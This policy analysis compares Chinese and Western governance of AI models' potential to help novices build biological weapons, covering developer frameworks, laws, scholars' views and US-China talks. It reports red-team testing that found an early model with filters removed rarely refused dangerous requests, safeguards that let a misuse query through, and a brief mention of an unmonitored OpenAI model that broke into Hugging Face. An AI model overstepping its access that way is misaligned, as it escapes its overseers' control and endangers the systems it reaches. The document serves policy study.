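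Outside scrutiny in the West depends largely on developers inviting it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one example. On 26 October, OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation access to the model, including versions with some or all biological safeguards removed. SecureBio found that the model scored far above the median expert on its knowledge tests, and that an early version, with the outer filters switched off, rarely refused one class of dangerous request. SecureBio reported the refusal problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every such request. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

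SecureBio chose its own methods and published the results, including the weakness. But it had about two and a half weeks from first access to final report, and OpenAI could have released the model regardless of SecureBio's findings. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been protected even without the correction. The correction mattered more for people who got past the filters and for vetted customers who might use the model without those filters.

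Anthropic's policy requires the company to commission a full outside review only when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model able to automate AI research, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests one. Crossing the biological thresholds alone would not trigger this review. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomed the framework's new tracked level but found that the policy still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

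The rules differ in how far they cover unreleased models. In China, a developer that keeps a model in-house does not have to file anything. OpenAI's Critical level applies even to models the company does not plan to release. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover all its public models, but they must cover unreleased ones only for dangers such as AI sabotage or automated research. The reports could therefore omit a model that was dangerous only because of its biological knowledge until Anthropic released it.

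### One model in both systems

A hypothetical general chatbot gives novices measurable help with a pathogen. In a trial, 200 volunteers with a basic science education attempt harmless laboratory tasks that substitute for the real work. Of the 100 volunteers with only internet search, 8 succeed, compared with 24 of the 100 who also have the model. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A large American company and a large Chinese company each own an identical copy of the model, which exceeds the computing thresholds in the EU and California.

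The Framework directs the Chinese company to exclude sensitive weapons data from its training data, but no one checks whether it has. The American company has no legal duty to filter biological data out of its training data. If it sells in Europe, it must notify the European Commission that its model exceeds the computing threshold. This notice indicates that the model is powerful, but not whether it can provide knowledge of virology.

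The American company would probably run some biological tests, because its own policy and the two laws require it to assess the risk, though it might not pay for a trial with human volunteers. The Chinese company could complete filing without testing its model on any questions about pathogens, so it might never learn that the model triples the success rate. If it chose to follow the Shanghai guide, the test results would probably put the model in the yellow zone.

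A threefold gain does not settle whether the model has crossed a Western threshold. OpenAI's High level requires help that enables novices to create a known threat, and the trial covers only part of that process. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, points out that the wording doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Faced with this doubt, a company could apply the safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 when it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, or it could cite the doubt as a reason to wait.

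Suppose the American company decides that the threshold has been reached. It adds biology filters, keeps the unfiltered version for vetted laboratories and publishes a report. In Europe, it also sends its assessment to the AI Office. California does not approve or reject the launch. The Chinese company cannot open its chatbot to the public until it has completed filing, so officials could stop the launch, but nothing in the filing report would prompt them to.

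Suppose a user misuses the service by asking for help with the pathogen over several days. The American company's filters should block most of the requests, and it may close the account. SB 53 probably does not require a report, because its reporting duty for this kind of danger begins after harm has occurred. The Chinese company has fewer filters aimed at biology and may not notice the user. If it does, it must act against the illegal use, keep records and tell the authorities. China's legal duty to report therefore begins earlier, but American companies are better equipped to detect the misuse.

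The Chinese company next publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. If it ran no public service, it would have nothing to file with the CAC, and export control is the only law that gives the government an obvious way to intervene. The American company would have to publish a report under SB 53 before releasing its weights. Its own policy might also prevent the release, since a model that reaches the policy's thresholds must have its weights protected, although Google DeepMind allows open release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Once either model is online, neither government can make users keep the safeguards.

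A novice who has instructions still needs materials. In China, individuals may not buy listed biological items or experiment with pathogens. The United States criminalises biological weapons and requires anyone who holds the most dangerous agents to register, but an amateur can lawfully do much ordinary biology at home. Some preparations would therefore become illegal sooner under Chinese law. Neither country's AI rules apply at this stage.

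Almost none of these steps would apply to a small company with a specialised biological design tool. The tool would probably fall below the computing thresholds in California and the EU, and the company would not need to file it in China if it offered the tool for download without running a public service.

### Do both sides now describe the same risk?

The Chinese and Western rules are most alike on novices. Version 1.0 of the Framework, OpenAI's High level, Anthropic's lower threshold and the EU Code all describe AI that lets people attempt weapons they could not have made before. The steps in the Code, from design and acquisition to use, closely match the verbs in Version 1.0. Version 2.0 shifted its focus to extremists and terrorists, and OpenAI similarly explains its High level by the danger of more frequent terror attacks by non-state groups. The yellow line in the Shanghai guide also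 builds on Anthropic's earlier policy.

The differences have grown since Framework 1.0. TC260 shifted its focus from what novices could do to the spread of knowledge, while Anthropic and OpenAI added dangers that TC260 has never described, such as a well-funded team that designs a new pathogen or an AI system that runs the whole process with laboratory equipment. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new weapons in May to more closely match the threat it has in mind.

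Western texts also differ from one another in the scale of harm they cover. A chemical or biological attack that killed 60 people could meet the definition in SB 53. It would fall far short of OpenAI's standard for severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and even further short of Anthropic's higher threshold, which covers events at least as bad as COVID-19. The Western side therefore has no single risk to compare with China's if risks are matched by scale of harm.

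Framework 2.0 and OpenAI's policy address the same general scenario of terrorist misuse, but they define the risk differently for developers. A company could follow 2.0 by removing weapons documents from its training data without ever finding out whether this reduced uplift. Under OpenAI's policy, a company could leave every document in and still comply, provided its safeguards kept novices from getting dangerous help.

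### Are the Western rules stronger?

Much of the case for the Western rules comes from what companies have done under them. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before it was certain that it had to. OpenAI reserved its biology model for vetted users and corrected a weakness that an outside tester had found. According to Constantin, it also paused one kind of training for about two weeks when Astra approached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then confirmed in September that the model had reached that level and set out stronger safeguards for its release. That episode concerned hacking, but the same rule also governs biology. No comparable step by a Chinese company can be traced to TC260's Framework.

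These policies are also more binding than they were in 2024, because a large developer that publishes one and then ignores it now breaks California law. The EU goes further by letting the Commission demand information and impose fines that would hurt even a very large company.

However, the companies write these promises themselves and can change them. Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026. The version in force in May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model only if its abilities were well below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer commits Anthropic to meeting the industry-wide standard by itself. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless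 ones would set the pace.

This change is smaller for biology than it sounds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists the existing protections against chemical and biological misuse among the commitments that hold whatever competitors do. Anthropic no longer gives a general guarantee that it will keep the risk from its future models at an acceptable level, which could matter if a model became much more capable in biology.

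Thresholds also don't prevent a company from misjudging its own model. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities. California's legal penalties add limited pressure, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the main duties.

China's rules have more force because filing is compulsory for public chatbots. If TC260 added weapons to the filing standard, even firms that have never made a voluntary safety commitment would have to address them, whereas the major Western policies cover only a handful of companies.

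Western rules are currently stronger against biological weapons where the largest companies keep their models closed, because the models are tested for biological risk and the results affect what users can do. This advantage comes more from testing than from legal force, and most of it disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights. China requires a check before launch that officials could use to assess biological risk, but the check includes no questions about biology.

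## How seriously does the Chinese government take the danger?

Chinese officials have listed biological weapons among the dangers of AI since 2024, but they have said little in public about how likely or serious they think the danger is. When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry for its assessment in September 2026, the ministry did not give one. Senior officials speak more often about AI escaping human control and about cyberattacks. Chinese security scholars have discussed biological misuse in more detail and disagree about how worried governments should be.

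### Why does TC260 publish the Framework?

How much the Framework's weapons language matters depends partly on whom TC260 is writing for, a question Sheehan and Singer raised about version 2.0. If it is writing mainly for foreign governments, the document is mostly diplomacy, and a line about weapons of mass destruction may only show that China shares other countries' concerns. The same line is more likely to reflect what officials think, and to lead to rules, if the main readers are Chinese standards bodies, ministries and AI companies.

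Sheehan and Singer found evidence that the Framework is meant for both foreign and domestic audiences. TC260 published an official English translation with each version. In 2.0 it presented the first version as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese government proposal from 2023, and to build consensus among governments. But TC260 released 2.0 during the CAC's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. China used the UN meetings to promote a different initiative, which encourages other countries to spread AI through their economies as China has. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the Framework is mainly a domestic roadmap for standards and other regulatory tools, and that abroad it lets China lead by example.

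The roadmap has not yet led to a standard on biological weapons. Two years after version 1.0, the national standard behind the filing test has no weapons category. This is consistent with Sheehan and Singer, who did not predict that every item would become a standard. They counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and left open how the party ranks them.

According to Geopolitechs, the yearly revisions keep the CAC influential. That would explain why the weapons item stays in the document without leading to anything, since the CAC can easily add a danger to a guidance document and doing so commits no ministry to act. TC260's instruction on weapons data hardly changed between versions 1.0 and 2.0, although the newsletter's comparison of 1.0 to a declaration and 2.0 to an instruction manual may be fair for the document as a whole.

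The Foreign Ministry cited version 3.0 of the framework in its answer to a foreign reporter the day after the release, so a document that TC260 writes mainly for Chinese readers can also be useful to diplomats. Geopolitechs expected a clearer division, in which the new World AI Cooperation Organization would represent China abroad and the CAC would keep to domestic regulation.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an expert explainer on version 2.0 that the Framework had brought existential risks into "policy considerations", and gave the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction as an example. This overstates the change on weapons, because TC260 had already warned about them in its February 2024 filing document and in version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer consider such explainers useful evidence of how influential scholars read a document, but an imperfect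 guide to what regulators will do.

Sheehan and Singer are more sceptical. They think the government has written its binding rules mainly to control political content, and they expected that priority to continue. They also judged that China gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice.

Events in 2026 complicate the sceptical view. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports the opinion of Leia Wang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that Beijing shifted in 2026 from regulating AI-generated content to regulating AI's actions. In guidelines on AI agents issued in May, the CAC and other agencies asked developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

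The CAC therefore no longer regulates only to control content. This makes the lack of rules on AI and biology harder to excuse as a side effect of political censorship, because regulators have shown that they can act on dangers unrelated to political speech. They chose to regulate companion chatbots and agents first.

These explanations can all be partly true. A yearly document can keep the CAC influential, guide standards writers on some risks and give diplomats something to cite. The follow-up to each version is better evidence of the government's priorities than the text, and there was very little follow-up on biological weapons.

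### The Foreign Ministry's reply

The most direct official statement on AI and biological weapons is still Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun's reply of 15 September 2026, in which he cited version 3.0 of the Framework but did not mention biology. According to Beijing Daily, Bloomberg asked the question after that day's press conference. The reporter also asked whether the ministry could expand on its response the previous day to American technology executives who wanted to slow the development of frontier AI.

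Yicai published Guo's reply in full. He said that faster progress in the technology made it more important to set the right direction, regulate precisely and improve measures against loss of control in good time. He then described China's efforts, from laws to ethics rules. He ended by calling for "true multilateralism" with the United Nations as the main channel, and said that individual countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone.

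Guo's promise to prevent "abuse and malicious use" could just as easily refer to fraud or fake videos. His other phrase, "inherent and derivative" risks, leaves out application risks, the Framework's category for deliberate misuse. Xi Jinping had named the same two kinds of risk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, so Guo was probably repeating a familiar phrase rather than signalling that misuse mattered less.

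Guo did not say how likely Beijing thinks such misuse is, whether any Chinese agency has tested models for it, or which ministry would act on a warning. Chinese readers may not have learned much about the question either, because Xinhua's headline was about the remarks on multilateralism.

The reply is only weak evidence that the government is unconcerned. Spokespeople rarely give risk assessments, and the more politically sensitive half of the question was about slowing AI development. A government with a detailed assessment of biological threats would have good reasons to keep it secret. The reply does show that the ministry either had no prepared public position on AI and biological weapons or chose not to use one.

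### What other officials emphasise

The official statements that AsiaOne collected around the release of 3.0 were mainly about loss of control and attacks on computer systems, and none concerned biology. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. China's deputy representative at the United Nations urged governments to be cautious about military AI.

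The government came closer in an earlier text, the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which Li Qiang quotes in the Tsinghua report. There it called for countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups. These are roughly the people TC260 had in mind in the weapons item of 2.0, although the quoted passage does not mention weapons.

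Keeping AI under human control does little to prevent biological misuse, because a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot already controls it. A government could achieve everything Xi called for without reducing this danger.

There are plausible reasons why biology gets less attention. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control, so the party has its own motive to take that risk seriously. Cyberattacks involve a rival state whose companies own the most capable models, as Chen's article showed. A small group that misuses a model to grow a pathogen doesn't challenge the party's authority as directly, and it isn't part of the competition with Washington. Responsibility is also split between internet regulators and the health, agriculture and science ministries, so no single agency gains much by raising the problem.

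### The debate among security scholars

The Tsinghua report, from March 2026, addresses the questions Guo left open. It was published by the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, which does commissioned research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. Officials may therefore read the center's work, but the report's six authors write as scholars and differ in how they describe the danger.

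| Author | How the danger arises | How great it is | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu Chuanying | People get round a model's safeguards to learn about materials or make a biological agent more harmful | AI lowers the threshold for existing risks, including bioterrorism | Joint tests of frontier models, and evaluation standards that countries recognise mutually |
| Xiao Qian | Models condense scattered expert knowledge for people without training | Low probability, extremely severe consequences | Tests of misuse by non-experts before release, staged access, and delayed publication of weights |
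| Sun Chenghao | Terrorists gain chemical and biological knowledge they lacked | Terrorist use of language models is still scattered and experimental | Multilateral export controls on powerful models, and identity checks by cloud providers |
| Li Qiang | Harmful knowledge becomes easier to find and learn | Misuse by non-state actors is real, not imagined | Limits on deploying high-risk models |
| Qi Haotian | Design tools combine with weak laboratories, available materials and shared know-how | High only when these conditions coincide | Matching safeguards in both countries, technical exchanges and joint scenario discussions |
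| Zheng Lefeng | AI spreads faster than any earlier strategic technology | A real threat to both China and the United States | Renewed official talks, agreed red lines, then wider agreement through the United Nations |

Xiao and Qi disagree mainly over what holds a would-be attacker back. Xiao thinks the critical change is that a model can combine public information and explain it to someone who would otherwise need years of training. In Xiao's view, a model can therefore be dangerous without inventing a weapon or having access to secret data. Qi gives more weight to the other things an attacker needs, and wants governments to assess "situational risk" as well as the model's abilities. Qi thinks that identifying which combinations of the two are dangerous helps avoid alarmism.

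This difference leads to different policies. If knowledge is the main obstacle, it makes sense to control which models people can obtain. Sun therefore wants to bring highly capable models under multilateral export controls, a notable proposal from a Chinese scholar, since American export controls on AI are aimed largely at China. Sun acknowledges that such rules mostly serve technological competition, but argues that they also keep some unidentified users away from powerful models. Sun also wants governments to make their own open-source developers responsible for overseeing their models after release, which is difficult once anyone can run a copy.

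Qi argues against broad limits on the spread of AI abilities, because they could hold back poorer countries and legitimate research. Qi would focus on specific uses, such as designing pathogens or getting around safety procedures, and on the authorities that supervise them. Controls on laboratories and materials, where China's biosecurity law is already strongest, would matter more under this approach.

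The report has less evidence on biological misuse than on other kinds. The real cases Sun describes concern propaganda and radicalisation. In one, supporters of an Islamic State branch used an AI-generated newsreader to publicise the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. In another, a British man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 had talked for weeks with a chatbot that encouraged his fantasies.

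On chemical and biological weapons, Xiao relies on tests by OpenAI and RAND, and RAND's test used only American models. Xiao does not cite Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests of Chinese models, which would have been more useful for deciding what Chinese developers should do. Xiao also acknowledges that the main international assessment of AI risks mostly describes possible routes to harm and that documented cases are still scarce.

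Some cases have since appeared. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 commentary by its biosecurity specialist Nathan Paxton, notes that Anthropic had just documented misuse that could support the development of biological weapons, for the first time in its threat reports. Google had also reported a user who tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. In one of Anthropic's cases, the company's safeguards let the model answer because the research was about attenuation, which means weakening a pathogen, as vaccine makers do. The cases support Xiao's view that the danger is more than theoretical. They also show how hard it is to tell a hostile user from a legitimate researcher, but not that anyone came close to a weapon.

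Several authors see misuse by non-state actors as an unusually good subject for cooperation with the United States. Zheng gives three reasons: both countries face the threat, the subject is more technical than ideological, and neither country would have to accept limits on its own AI development. Xiao worries that governments are instead shifting from "AI safety" to "AI security", and points to the new name of Britain's AI Security Institute. Xiao argues that treating everything as a national security matter makes cooperation harder, even on dangers that no country can handle alone. The shift is harder to see in Chinese documents because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

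### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

The biological question came up at the Foreign Ministry during a dispute about the pace of AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development, which he said would require cooperation with China. He also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies and still supported export controls on advanced chips. According to The News International, the Foreign Ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

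Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the press that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, because it regards AI as essential to its sovereignty. That is understandable, since a pause combined with chip controls would keep China in second place. But China can reject the plan and still share the concerns behind it. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume. The Framework updates he singled out were on agents, cyberattacks by frontier models and AI that improves itself, but not biology, so the agreement may be weakest on the subject Bloomberg asked about.

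### What the Trump-Xi meetings produced

China and the United States first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Zheng, the talks stalled without substantive progress, partly because of the change of government in Washington. They resumed in September 2026 as part of the trade negotiations. The Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

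Days later, Xi met President Trump in Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). According to a White House statement reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. None of these accounts mentions an agreement on biological weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026), David Sacks found no headway on regulating AI development.

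The incident channel could in principle carry a warning about biological misuse. If an American company found that someone in China was using its model to plan work on a dangerous pathogen, Washington could alert Beijing, where the police and health authorities have the power to inspect the laboratory. But Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes the channel as little more than an open line between the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical experts. Both men lead the trade talks, and a warning about a pathogen would have to pass through them to reach anyone able to judge it.

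Yang argues that the two governments have copied the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which suited weapons that a few states kept in known places. In Yang's view, AI needs an early-warning system closer to those for disease. Qi had made a similar suggestion in the Tsinghua report, pointing to the networks that connect health authorities, laboratories, international organisations and companies. These networks would be directly relevant to biological misuse, because they might be the first to detect an attack.

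Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is very difficult because both see AI as a source of global advantage. Other analysts interviewed for the article said that terrorist attacks using AI are a danger to both countries.

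Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described warm gestures alongside continuing disputes over AI chips. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it covers armies, not the people outside them whom TC260 worried about in the weapons items of 1.0 and 2.0.

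Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the new dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is a more useful idea for biology, because researchers in both countries already test models for dangerous biological knowledge and could compare their methods. However, the most informative test questions are also the most sensitive, and each side might hesitate to show the other what it considers dangerous. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

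### Could suspicion be a bigger danger than the technology?

Most of this debate is about terrorists and other small groups, but Paxton, in a commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, raises a danger that comes from governments. He argues that it is hard to know whether a state wants biological weapons because most of the tools are dual-use, so governments judge each other's intentions partly by their wider relationship. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act on their perceptions, tend to assume the worst about rivals and let suspicion in one area spread to others.

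Paxton then applies this to AI. American politicians and executives talk about denying China the benefits of AI, while prominent voices warn that the same technology might destroy humanity. Chinese leaders could reasonably see exclusion from such a technology as a threat, even if Washington tried to reassure them. They might then revise their view of what the United States would do with superior AI, including whether it would seek a biological weapon. If China took precautions in response, the United States could see those as hostile. Political scientists call this spiral a security dilemma.

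Chinese officials' existing statements give the argument some support. Chen, a senior minister, treats American models as a danger to China, and Beijing has long demanded explanations about American military biological laboratories. But Chen wrote about attacks on computer networks, and neither Xi nor Guo linked American AI to biological weapons in their September remarks. Paxton describes how Chinese perceptions might change but gives no evidence that they have.

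If Paxton is right, the Framework's measures would do little to help, because TC260 wrote them for developers whose models a novice or a terrorist might use. Chatbot safeguards do not show Beijing or Washington what happens in the other country's laboratories, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who might settle such doubts.
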